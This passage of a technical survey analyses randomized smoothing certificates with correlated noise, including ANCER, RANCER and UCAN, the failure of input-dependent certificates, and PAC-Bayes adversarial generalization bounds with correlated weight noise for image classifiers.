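Their image experiments show that small perturbations can carry patterns that genuinely predict the label, but not that these patterns lie along low-variance directions of the data's covariance, as they do in the two-Gaussian model. They perturbed CIFAR-10 training images slightly so that an ordinary network assigned each to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images with those classes, which look wrong to a person. A new network trained on this set still reached 63.3% accuracy on the normal test set, compared with 95.3% after normal training. When they chose the wrong class by a fixed rule, so that visible features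 pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was 43.7%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing.

The distinction between unequal and correlated data is sharper when an adversary may change a few coordinates by any amount, because this threat model, unlike the Euclidean ball, is tied to the coordinate axes. In *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) point out that every linear classifier then fails completely, since one unbounded change can outweigh everything else. Their alternative classifier first discards coordinates that would do more harm than good. It then multiplies each remaining coordinate by its weight, removes the largest and smallest products, and adds up the rest.

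Discarding a coordinate doesn't change the other weights when the covariance is diagonal, but with correlated data they have to change, because some of them cancelled noise shared with the discarded coordinate. The error bound of Delgosha and colleagues also multiplies the adversary's effect by a factor that equals 1 for any diagonal covariance and about 2.7 for 100 coordinates with pairwise correlation 0.5. Because this is an upper bound, the factor may reflect the proof technique rather than a real weakness. Their proof that the classifier is asymptotically optimal covers only diagonal covariances.

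## Certified regions when the smoothing noise is correlated

Randomized smoothing inverts the flip-probability calculation. A defender measures how often the label stays the same under added noise and uses that frequency to calculate how far an adversary would have to move the input to change the majority vote.

### From votes to a radius

With isotropic noise, the defender takes any base classifier f and an input x, draws many noise vectors from N(0, σ²I), adds each one to x and records the label that f gives the noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common label. Suppose that label has probability at least pA and every other label has probability at most pB. Then g returns the same label for every input within Euclidean distance

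R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function Φ. If the defender simply bounds pB by 1 − pA, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Lecuyer and colleagues and Li and colleagues introduced the method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this radius in 2019. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) outlines the proof. An adversary moves x by δ, and the proof identifies the base classifier that does worst after the move, among all those that give the winning label to a share pA of the noisy copies of x. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart, this classifier is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share of votes for the winning label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half while ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA).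 Every other base classifier with the same pA does at least as well, so the radius holds even for networks too complex to analyse.

The exact value of pA is unknown, so the defender has to estimate it. Usually, the defender picks the label using 100 noisy copies of the image, then uses 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on pA at 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies receive that label, the bound is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. A larger radius requires a larger σ, which makes the image harder to classify. Reshaping the noise is an attempt to avoid this trade-off.

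### The ellipsoid

The general case needs no new proof, only a change of variables. Let the noise have any invertible covariance Σ, and write it as Σ^(1/2)u, where u is standard isotropic noise. Set z = Σ^(−1/2)x and define a new base classifier f′(z) = f(Σ^(1/2)z). Then

f(x + Σ^(1/2)u) = f′(z + u),

so smoothing f at x with correlated noise is the same as smoothing f′ at z with isotropic noise of variance 1. The isotropic theorem holds for every base classifier, including f′. It guarantees a constant label while z moves by less than ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)). Moving x by δ moves z by Σ^(−1/2)δ, whose length is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), so the certified region is

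√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The left side is the Mahalanobis norm of δ, and the region is an ellipsoid with the same shape as the noise. (At exact equality the two leading labels could tie, a detail that most papers ignore.)

Eiras and colleagues derive the same region differently. They show that Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share changes by at most 1 per unit of Mahalanobis length, and they note that two papers from 2020 had derived similar results in their appendices. For Gaussian noise and Euclidean length, this argument gives the same ellipsoid as the change of variables, although Hong and colleagues, who use the change of variables, present it as tighter than this kind of argument.

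The theorem fails if Σ has a zero eigenvalue, because the noise then has no variance in the corresponding direction. Hong and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to the diagonal, which makes the certificate valid, but the certified region barely extends in that direction. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead removes features that matter little statistically but are vulnerable to attack, and smooths in the remaining low-dimensional space. If a classifier ignores a direction, moving an input along it cannot change the prediction, so the certified region can extend without limit in that direction.

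In the two-pixel example, let both variances be 1, the correlation 0.8, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. The right side of the inequality is Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and the square roots of the eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2 are 1.34 and 0.45. The table compares the resulting ellipse with the circle from isotropic noise of the same total variance. Its last column is the proxy radius, which is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid. Eiras and colleagues use it to compare volumes.

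| Noise | pA | Longest semi-axis | Shortest semi-axis | Proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Tilted ellipse | 0.9 | 1.72 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Tilted ellipse | 0.951 | 2.22 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Tilted ellipse | 0.998 | 3.84 | 1.28 | 2.22 |

At the same vote share pA, the ellipse certified with correlated noise has 60% of the area of the circle certified with isotropic noise, and the largest circle that fits inside the ellipse has less than half the isotropic circle's radius. Under correlated noise, pA must reach 0.951 for the ellipse to match the isotropic circle's area, and 0.998 for the inscribed circle to match its radius.

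These losses occur in any number of dimensions. The proxy radius is proportional to the geometric mean of the square roots of the eigenvalues, and the radius of the inscribed ball is proportional to the smallest of these square roots. For a fixed total variance, both radii are largest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so correlated noise can increase either one only by raising pA. In the example with 100 coordinates and pairwise correlation 0.5, the proxy radius is 0.72 times its isotropic value and the inscribed ball's radius is 0.71 times, while a single semi-axis is 7.1 times as long.

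### Where a higher vote share comes from

For a linear classifier with unit weight vector w and an input at distance m from the decision boundary, the top-class probability pA is Φ(m/√(wᵀΣw)), and the certified region is the ellipsoid √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ m/√(wᵀΣw). This ellipsoid touches the decision boundary for every choice of Σ. The largest ball inside it has radius m√(λ/wᵀΣw), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. This radius never exceeds m, which isotropic noise already certifies.

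Suppose the two-pixel classifier relies on the difference between the pixels and m is 1.28, which gives pA = 0.9 with isotropic noise. The tilted noise rarely changes the difference, so pA rises to 0.998 and the certified region becomes the ellipse in the last row of the table. This ellipse contains the circle and extends three times as far parallel to the boundary. If the classifier relies on the sum instead, pA drops to 0.83 and the semi-axes shrink to 1.28 and 0.43. Good smoothing noise is therefore the reverse of harmful noise. It has little variance along the direction to the boundary, and the rest of its variance is in directions that do not change the label.

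For other classifiers, the inscribed ball can grow. Noise with covariance Σ is the sum of isotropic noise of variance λ and an independent remainder with covariance Σ − λI. Averaging f over the remainder first gives a softer classifier, whose isotropic certificate is the inscribed ball. The remainder therefore improves the worst-case radius only if averaging over it makes the classifier more confident at x. This could happen, for example, if x is near a small region of wrong labels and the remainder moves most samples past it.

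### Letting an optimizer choose the noise

Most published methods fit the noise to each input separately, because the direction to the boundary varies between inputs. ANCER, the method of Eiras and colleagues, starts from the isotropic σ that gives the input its largest certified ball. It then adjusts one standard deviation per coordinate through 100 steps of gradient ascent on the proxy radius. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained on isotropic noise, it certified 77% of test images at radius 0.5, against 62% for isotropic noise fitted to each input and 51% for a fixed σ. On ImageNet at radius 1, the corresponding figures were 62%, 46% and 41%. These are the radii of balls inscribed in the certified regions, so the gains aren't only in volume.

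ANCER keeps every standard deviation at or above its isotropic starting value, so its noise has at least as much total power as the isotropic noise it is compared with, and usually more. The comparison shows that the combined procedure works, but it does not isolate the effect of the noise's shape at equal power. It also does not test the effect of correlation, because ANCER's noise is axis-aligned.

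*RANCER* (Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) extends the procedure to correlated noise. It computes the Hessian of the loss at each input, takes the Hessian's eigenvectors as the axes of the ellipsoid, and optimizes the variances along them. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method certified in the paper's experiments.

| Noise | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
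|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, fixed | 56% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Isotropic, fitted per input | 38% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| Axis-aligned, fitted per input (ANCER) | 75% | 43% | 22% | 7% |
| Correlated, fitted per input (RANCER) | 81% | 48% | 28% | 11% |

Rotating the axes added 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 6 to 37 from allowing unequal variances. Measured by proxy radius, rotation added 1 to 7 points. The table is probably a better guide to the gain from rotation than to the gain from unequal variances, because the fitted isotropic baseline looks weak. At radius 0.25 it certifies fewer images than the fixed noise it should improve on. The ANCER figures are also lower than those Eiras and colleagues published, although the published figures take the best result over several training noise levels.

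Rumezhak and colleagues give two incompatible reasons for their choice of axes. In the method section, they describe the Hessian's top eigenvector as the least robust direction and recommend more noise there to protect it. In a later section, illustrated with two-dimensional data, they describe the same eigenvector as a safe direction in which the region can expand. The second-order expansion of the loss supports neither reason, since noise with covariance Σ raises the average loss by ½tr(ΣH), where H is the Hessian, and variance along the top eigenvector raises it fastest. This may explain why they got worse results when they used the Hessian's eigenvalues directly as noise strengths. Their certificates do not depend on either reason, because any set of perpendicular axes gives a valid ellipsoid.

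Their printed certificate contains an error. They write the covariance as UΣ̂Uᵀ, with the axes in U and the variances in the diagonal matrix Σ̂, but their inequality bounds √(δᵀΣ̂⁻¹δ) when it should bound √(δᵀUΣ̂⁻¹Uᵀδ). Without the rotation, the formula describes an ellipsoid aligned with the pixel axes. For the tilted two-pixel noise at pA = 0.9, it would certify a change of 1.72 to pixel 1 alone, when the true limit is 0.77. Both ellipsoids have the same volume and inscribed ball, so the error does not affect the scores in the table, but anyone who used the printed formula to check a particular perturbation could get the wrong answer.

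Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon (2022), in *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification*, optimize the whole covariance matrix, including the directions of its axes, because ANCER's results change when the data is rotated. Ordinary gradient steps can produce a matrix that is not a valid covariance, so they use steps that follow the curved space of valid ones. They tested the method on MNIST, where a symmetric matrix for 784 pixels has 307,720 free entries, and estimated each gradient from 20,000 noise samples, compared with ANCER's 100. The method beat ANCER at nearly all proxy radii, and the gap widened beyond a radius of 3. It did slightly worse at small radii for the network trained with the least noise. They consider the method feasible for CIFAR-10 but very challenging for ImageNet.

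Hong and colleagues report by far the largest gains for UCAN, their method from October 2025. Their theorem certifies the region ‖M⁻¹δ‖ₚ ≤ R for noise Mε, where ε is isotropic and M (their Σ) is any invertible matrix. The noise covariance is proportional to MMᵀ, so the theorem allows correlation. But M is diagonal in all their experiments, so the experiments don't test correlated noise.

UCAN's headline result is a 182.6% relative improvement in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.25, where it certified 65% of test images and the best competitor certified 23%. Its advantage shrinks at smaller radii, and on ImageNet ANCER was ahead up to radius 1.5. UCAN's CIFAR-10 table also understates ANCER's accuracy, because it uses results from a network trained with one particular method. For example, the table lists 34% for ANCER at radius 1, but ANCER reached 53% with a network trained by the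 procedure of Cohen and colleagues, which is still well below UCAN's 77%.

In UCAN, a small network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel of each input. The mean does not appear in the certificate, because adding a constant to the noise leaves its shape unchanged, but a well-chosen mean can raise pA considerably. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022), an earlier version of the idea, suggests that the mean moves an input towards the centre of its class. Some or most of UCAN's gain may therefore come from the mean rather than the shape of the noise.

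### Volume or worst-case radius

Volume is a poor guide to security in high dimensions. At ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, making one semi-axis of an ellipsoid a thousand times shorter lowers its proxy radius by less than 0.005%, although an adversary needs only that one direction to attack. For a linear classifier, a defender can also make the proxy radius arbitrarily large by adding noise parallel to the boundary, without changing the distance m to the nearest error.

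Eiras and colleagues guard against this by counting an ellipsoid as superior only if it contains the best isotropic ball. Hong and colleagues likewise treat the worst-case radius as the formal guarantee and volume as an auxiliary measure. They trained one version of UCAN for volume and another for radius. On CIFAR-10, the volume version reached a proxy radius of 2.25 on 57% of images, and the radius version reached an ordinary radius of 2.25 on 65%. Since an ellipsoid's proxy radius is never smaller than the radius of its inscribed ball, the radius version must also have done better on volume. On ImageNet, the volume version had the higher figures.

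The inscribed ball is the right score when nothing is known about the adversary, but it leaves out the parts of an ellipsoid that lie beyond the ball. If a threat model specifies an ellipsoid in advance, a better score is the share of inputs whose certified region contains it. For example, the adversary with the tilted covariance and a Mahalanobis budget of 1 has an allowed set with semi-axes of 1.34 and 0.45. At pA = 0.9, the matching correlated noise certifies the whole set, because its Mahalanobis radius of 1.28 exceeds the budget. Isotropic noise with the same power and the same pA does not, because it certifies a circle of radius 1.28 and the set extends to 1.34. This is the clearest use for correlated noise, yet none of these methods starts from a stated ellipsoid, and all of them search for whichever shape gives a high score.

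### When every input has its own noise

Fitting the noise to each input invalidates the proof, because the theorem compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise distribution. A system that fits the noise to its input uses different distributions at these two points, and the worst-case base classifier is then no longer a half-space. Súkeník and colleagues show that if only σ varies, the worst-case classifier gives the wrong label either inside a ball or everywhere outside one.

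In high dimension, the length of isotropic noise hardly varies, so a small change in σ can reverse the majority label. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, noise with σ = 1 has a length of about 55.4, give or take 0.7, and noise with σ = 0.95 has a length of about 52.7. A base classifier that gives one label to points farther than 54 from x and another label to nearer points would give opposite majorities under the two noises, even at the same input. For pA = 0.999, Súkeník and colleagues calculate that σ at a neighbouring input must be at least 0.953 times σ at x on CIFAR-10, and at least 0.994 times on ImageNet. Below these ratios, no certificate is possible, however close the inputs are. The permitted difference in σ shrinks like 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, and certifying a useful distance requires the two values of σ to be even closer.

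Their theorems cover only a varying σ, but the same difficulty arises when the shape of the noise varies. Suppose the 3,072 values are grouped into 1,536 pairs, and the noise within each pair has correlation 0.8 at one input and −0.8 at a neighbouring input, with every variance equal to 1. The typical length of the noise is the same at both inputs. But the sum of the products within pairs is about 1,229 at the first input and −1,229 at the second, with a standard deviation of 50 at each, so a base classifier can tell the two noise distributions apart almost without error. A method that rotates the axes of its noise between nearby inputs therefore loses its guarantee, even if the variance of every pixel stays the same.

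Súkeník and colleagues also build a version in which σ changes slowly enough for a valid proof. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that this version brought no notable improvement over a fixed σ.

ANCER and RANCER instead use a memory that stores each certified input with its label and certified region. For a new input, the system computes a label and a region, then compares the region with every stored region that has a different label. If the new input lies inside one of those regions, the system abstains. If the regions only overlap, it shrinks the new one until they no longer do. A perturbed copy of a stored input that stays within the certified region therefore cannot receive a different label, though the system may abstain.

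This protects only inputs that the system has already seen. If the perturbed image arrives first, the system may store the wrong label and later abstain on the clean image. An attacker can also send a perturbed image whose clean original never arrives. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that the order of inputs matters but found the effect almost negligible, and none of their test images fell inside a stored region with a different label. This result is reassuring for ordinary test images, which lie far apart, but an adversary would choose the inputs and their order.

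With the memory, correlation also requires more computation and storage. Each new input must be compared with all the stored ones, and checking whether two regions overlap takes full-matrix calculations for rotated ellipsoids but only a sum over coordinates for axis-aligned ones. RANCER took 19.1 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 7.65 for ANCER, and its Hessian calculations cut the batch size from 128 to at most 4. It must also store a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix of axes for every input, which takes about 38 megabytes in single precision, or 380 gigabytes for the 10,000 test images. Labarbarie and colleagues describe no such repair. They say that their procedure defines and optimizes a separate network for each input, so their certificates hold for those separate networks, not for one classifier that chooses its own noise.

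Hong and colleagues argue that UCAN needs no memory because it computes the noise parameters from the clean input x and holds them fixed for every perturbation of x, so the standard proof applies. The argument is mathematically correct, but the classifier it certifies cannot be run in deployment, where the system receives x + δ and has no access to x. Their prediction algorithm instead computes the noise from the input it receives.

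In an extreme case, the noise generator contains an ordinary, undefended classifier and returns the offset that moves the input onto a stored example of the predicted class. If the offset is fixed at its value for x, nearly all noisy copies land near the right example, so pA is close to 1 and the certified radius can be as large as the spacing between examples allows. But in use the offset changes with the input, so a tiny perturbation that fools the undefended classifier sends the input to the wrong example. The system therefore has no robustness, even though the theorem remains true.

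Nothing shows that UCAN's trained generator behaves this badly, but some results suggest that its offsets carry much of the information about the class. UCAN certifies 48% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of 16/255 to every pixel value. Because its standard deviations are limited to 1, the predicted class must receive at least 99.97% of the votes on each of those images, even though the noise has a standard deviation at or near the full range of a pixel. Hong and colleagues observe that the generator produces large mean offsets to compensate for strong noise.

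Hong and Hong came closest to testing the certificates when they attacked images before certifying them. The attack lowered the share of images classified correctly with a certificate from 57% to 40% for their method, and from 44% to 30% for fixed isotropic noise. But the attack could change every pixel value by 16/255, which can add up to a Euclidean distance of 24 on an ImageNet-sized image, far beyond any certified radius in the paper. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the certificates fail within their stated radius. Testing that would require an attack limited to that radius and aimed at the whole system, including the generator.

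Noise that is the same for every input avoids the problem. UCAN includes two such versions, and their results are its most trustworthy but least impressive. One uses a preset pattern with less noise at the centre of the image, and the other learns a single pattern for the whole dataset. Both increased the certified volume. The learned pattern also modestly improved the worst-case radius, while the preset one improved it slightly on MNIST but did worse than isotropic noise on CIFAR-10.

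### Certificates for a box

Two papers from 2020 showed that randomized smoothing performs poorly in high dimension when every pixel may change by up to ε (the ℓ∞ box). This raises the question of whether correlated noise could do better.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit that holds for every noise distribution, including correlated noise. Smoothing can protect all base classifiers against a shift only if the noise and its shifted copy are hard to tell apart. For shifts in an ℓ∞ ball, this requires the noise variance in at least 99% of the coordinates to grow in proportion to the dimension d. The paper assumes independent coordinates only for its further claim that the noise must have heavy tails. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves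 similar limits for independent, identically distributed noise and for noise spread uniformly over certain regions, so its theorems do not cover correlated Gaussians.

For Gaussian noise, a direct calculation gives a sharper bound. Let r = ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)). The certificate covers the box only if δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is at most r² at every corner. The average of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ over the corners is ε²tr(Σ⁻¹), and tr(Σ⁻¹) is at least d²/tr(Σ), so the average variance per coordinate must be at least ε²d/r², whatever the correlation. Isotropic noise attains this minimum. With ε = 8/255 and r at its practical limit of 3.8, the noise needs a root-mean-square standard deviation of at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

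Making the noise smoother or rougher does little to reduce it in the patterns that a classifier needs, at least when the noise has the same statistics everywhere in a grey-scale image. If an adversary changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign in a unit-length pattern u, the image moves by ε‖u‖₁ along u, where ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the noise variance along u must then be at least ε²‖u‖₁²/r². The principal directions of such noise are approximately waves, for which ‖u‖₁ is about 0.9√d. The variance along every wave, coarse or fine, must therefore be at least 81% of what isotropic noise would give it.

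The limit is milder for Euclidean balls. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound by Wu and colleagues for any continuous noise that is symmetric about zero, which includes correlated Gaussians. This bound limits the certified radius to 5/√d times a high quantile of the noise's length. Isotropic noise has a length of about σ√d, so its limit is roughly 5σ in any dimension, not far above the 3.8σ that can be certified with 100,000 votes. The limit shrinks with dimension only if the length of the noise has to stay fixed.

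## Generalization bounds with correlated noise on the weights

Whereas a certificate covers a single input, a generalization bound limits how much higher a network's error rate can be on new inputs than on its training data. Both error rates can be measured under adversarial attack. The Gaussian noise in this section is added to the network's weights and is used only in the proof.

### Why the proof needs noise

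The PAC-Bayes theorem is about random networks. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a distribution P over weights, called the prior. After training, the analyst adds random noise u to the trained weights w. With 99% probability over the draw of m training examples, the average test error of the noisy networks is at most their average training error plus

2√(2(KL + ln(200m)) / (m − 1)).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, of w + u from P. The same measure gave the penalty for correlation, in nats, for linear classifiers. It is large if the noisy weights were improbable under P. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which weights that fit the training data closely may lie far from the prior.

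In practice people use one network, not a random family. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, bridge the gap with a margin. They count a training example as an error unless the correct class outscores every other class by more than γ. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Then the test error of the noiseless network is at most this stricter training error plus

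4√((KL + ln(600m)) / (m − 1)).

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so with 50,000 training images, as in CIFAR-10, the bound is vacuous once KL passes about 3,100 nats.

Stronger noise lowers KL, because the prior then covers the blurred weights more easily, but it also changes the scores more. Neyshabur and colleagues limit that change for networks with n layers and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. If U_l is the noise on the weight matrix W_l of layer l and inputs have length at most B, the scores change by at most

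eB · ∏‖W_l‖ · Σ ‖U_l‖/‖W_l‖,

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. (This requires ‖U_l‖ to be at most 1/n of ‖W_l‖ in every layer.)

Spherical noise simplifies both calculations. If the noise and the prior both have covariance σ²I, the two Gaussians differ only in their means, so KL is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). For layers of width h, a standard result on random matrices shows that ‖U_l‖ is below σ√(2h ln(4nh)) in all layers with probability at least one half. The proof then substitutes the largest σ that the margin allows into KL. Since the prior cannot depend on the trained weights, Neyshabur and colleagues repeat the calculation for a grid of values of σ, which adds only a logarithmic term. They hoped that other priors and noise distributions would give tighter bounds.

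### Adding an adversary

The adversarial version counts an example as an error if some allowed perturbation makes the network fail. This complicates the proof because the worst perturbation depends on the weights. When noise changes the weights, the adversary's input changes too, so the proof has to compare scores at two different inputs.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, prove separate bounds for three gradient-based attacks. For two of the attacks, they assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has length at least κ everywhere near the data. Their bound for a single-step attack of size ε contains the ratio ε/κ, so it grows without limit as κ approaches zero. They report that the assumption held in their experiments, but Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially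 Robust Generalization*, consider it hard to verify.

Xiao and colleagues remove the assumption by comparing worst-case margins, where the worst-case margin is the smallest lead of one class over another anywhere in the adversary's ball. If noise on the weights changes the lead by at most t everywhere in the ball, it changes the smallest lead by at most t, even if the minimum then occurs at a different point. An attack increases an input's norm by at most ε, so the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues carries over with B + ε in place of B. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) identifies the same step, controlling how weight noise changes the robust margin, as the key to a bound for graph networks.

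Xiao and colleagues extend the argument from a ball to any set of allowed inputs, and the penalty depends only on the length of the set's longest member. For an adversary with a Mahalanobis budget of ε, that length is at most B + ε√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. An axis-aligned ellipsoid and a tilted one with the same eigenvalues therefore get the same penalty from this formula. Correlation between input coordinates can still change the training error under attack, but this kind of bound can't show whether the correlation makes generalization harder.

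All these bounds are enormous in practice. For a VGG network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues measured a gap of 51 percentage points between training and test error under attack, while their bound on that gap was 6 × 10¹⁰. With ordinary training, the gap was 9 points and the bound 1.3 × 10⁹. The bound is larger where the gap is larger, and they attribute much of the difference to the larger weight norms that adversarial training produces. But both bounds are far too large to guarantee anything about an error rate. At best, such formulas can help researchers choose which properties of a network to measure or penalize.

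### Replacing the spherical noise

In *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022) call the assumption of spherical noise unrealistic and allow the noise on weights in the same layer to be correlated. Their version builds on the bound of Farnia and colleagues. A later, extended version by Jin and colleagues builds on the bound of Xiao and colleagues, so it no longer needs κ. In both versions, the noise in layer l has covariance σ²R_l, where R_l is a correlation matrix. Every weight's noise therefore has the same variance σ², so this theory covers correlation alone, unlike most of the work on certificates.

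The new term comes from the divergence between two Gaussians. For a layer with k weights, the relative entropy of N(w, σ²R) from the spherical prior N(0, σ²I) is

½[tr(R) − k + ‖w‖²/σ² − ln det R].

The trace of R is k, so the first two terms cancel and leave

‖w‖²/(2σ²) − ½ ln det R.

The first part is the spherical result, and the second is what correlation adds. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues of R. Since these average 1, their product is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if R = I. The second part is therefore never negative. It is the correlation term in the anisotropy of input noise, applied here to weights.

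Correlation also affects how much the noise can change the scores. If the entries of an h × h noise matrix are independent, its spectral norm is about 2σ√h for large h. If all the entries rise and fall together, it is typically about σh, which is far larger for a wide layer. Jin and colleagues capture this with two h × h matrices, Rᶜ = E(UᵀU)/σ² for the columns and Rʳ = E(UUᵀ)/σ² for the rows. The entry of Rᶜ for two columns adds up the correlations between their noise, row by row, and Rʳ does the same for pairs of rows. From a result by Bandeira and Boedihardjo, they derive that, with probability at least one half,

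‖U_l‖ ≤ cσ(‖R_lᶜ‖^½ + ‖R_lʳ‖^½).

They call c a universal constant, although it grows slowly with the network's width and depth. Larger values of the two norms require a smaller σ to protect the margin, which increases ‖w‖²/(2σ²). The penalty in their Theorem III.2 is the square root of a sum that contains −Σ ln det R_l and the bound of Xiao and colleagues, rescaled by the square of Σ(‖R_lᶜ‖^½ + ‖R_lʳ‖^½).

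### Correlation only loosens this bound

A layer with three inputs and three outputs has nine weights. If the noise on every pair of weights has correlation 0.3, then R has one eigenvalue of 3.4 and eight of 0.7. Its determinant is 0.196, and −ln det R is 1.63, compared with 0 for independent noise. The largest eigenvalue of Rᶜ and of Rʳ is 4.8, compared with 3 for independent noise. The permitted σ² therefore falls by a factor of 1.6, which raises ‖w‖²/(2σ²) by 60%. This increase and the larger −ln det R both make the bound worse.

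For every correlation matrix R, the diagonal entries of Rᶜ and Rʳ all equal h, so the largest eigenvalue of each is at least h, and it equals h when R = I. The determinant term is also smallest at R = I. Independent noise therefore gives the tightest version of the theorem when the variances are equal and the prior is spherical.

Correlation loosens the bound severely in layers of realistic size. With a million weights and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, −½ ln det R is about 178,000 nats, and the other part of the KL divergence grows 300-fold. Even a correlation of about 0.006 adds roughly 3,100 nats through the determinant term, enough to make the bound vacuous for 50,000 training images.

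The constants in the appendix do not change this conclusion. The printed proof uses −ln det R, which is twice the term in the exact divergence. This overstates the penalty for correlation but leaves the bound valid. Jin and colleagues call Rᶜ and Rʳ correlation matrices, which suggests a norm of 1 for independent noise. The norm is h, which is correct because it gives the factor of h in the earlier bound when R = I. The theorem also divides the determinant term by γ², although the derivation does not. This error can matter because it understates the term for margins above 1, but correcting it would only increase the penalty for correlation.

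A more exact calculation would show that correlations can reduce the spectral norm of the noise, but at most by about half. The average squared norm is at least hσ² whatever the correlations, compared with about 4hσ² for independent noise in a wide layer. Approaching this lower bound would require almost perfect correlations, however, and −ln det R would then grow without bound.

Jin and colleagues conclude that training should push the weights towards a correlation matrix with a smaller spectral norm and a larger determinant. That follows if the noise must match a covariance estimated from the trained network, but the PAC-Bayes theorem does not require this. As Jin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper, the choice of prior and noise affects only the bound's tightness. An analyst can therefore use spherical noise for a network whose weights are strongly dependent without making a false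 assumption about the network. For fixed weights, reducing the estimated correlations brings the new bound closer to the existing spherical bound, but never below it. The new bound therefore gives at most a reason to decorrelate weights, and no evidence that a correlated noise model leads to tighter guarantees.

### What a correlated prior would change

Jin and colleagues made the noise correlated but kept the prior spherical, and this mismatch accounts for much of the KL term. If the prior has the same covariance σ²R as the noise, the determinants cancel and the KL term becomes wᵀR⁻¹w/(2σ²), half the squared Mahalanobis norm of the weights. This can be smaller than its value under the spherical prior if the weights lie along directions in which the noise has high variance.

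The table continues the example with nine weights. It gives the part of KL that depends on the weights as a multiple of its all-spherical value, with σ set by the bound on ‖U‖ above. The last column gives the part that does not depend on the weights.

| Noise | Prior | Weights all equal | Weights sum to zero | Random direction, average | Fixed cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | Spherical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
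| Correlated | Spherical | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Correlated | Correlated | 0.47 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Spherical | Correlated | 0.29 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

A correlated prior more than halves the main term when all the weights are equal, but increases it when they sum to zero or point in a random direction. The last row shows that the improvement comes from the prior. Keeping the noise spherical reduces the main term further because independent noise disturbs the scores less. Correlated noise avoids only the fixed half nat.

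The analyst has to choose the prior's correlations without looking at the training data. Estimating them from the trained weights and then applying the theorem as if they had been fixed in advance would invalidate the bound. *Conjugate Learning Theory* counts the ability to build structural knowledge into the prior as an advantage of PAC-Bayes, and *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the quality of the bound is sensitive to the choice of prior. Jin and colleagues do not try such a prior, but an analyst might, for instance, expect neighbouring weights in an image filter to be similar. A correct guess improves the bound, but a wrong one can make it worse than the bound from a spherical prior.

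### From the bound to a regularizer

Bounds that are too loose to guarantee anything can still motivate training methods. Farnia and colleagues used theirs to justify limiting the spectral norm of each layer, which raised the adversarial test accuracy of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the attack. Jin and colleagues' method, second-order statistics optimization (S²O), is adversarial training with an added penalty on correlation. It adds no noise to the weights, unlike methods that inject correlated noise during training.

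Several approximations separate the penalty from the theorem:

- Determinants and spectral norms are expensive to differentiate, so Jin and colleagues penalize the sum of the squared entries of R instead. They prove that this moves the theorem's terms in the right direction when all correlations are equal, and simulate 10,000 random nine-dimensional matrices for the general case.
- To estimate R, they use a Laplace approximation. It treats the loss as quadratic around the trained weights, so that the plausible weights form a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian.
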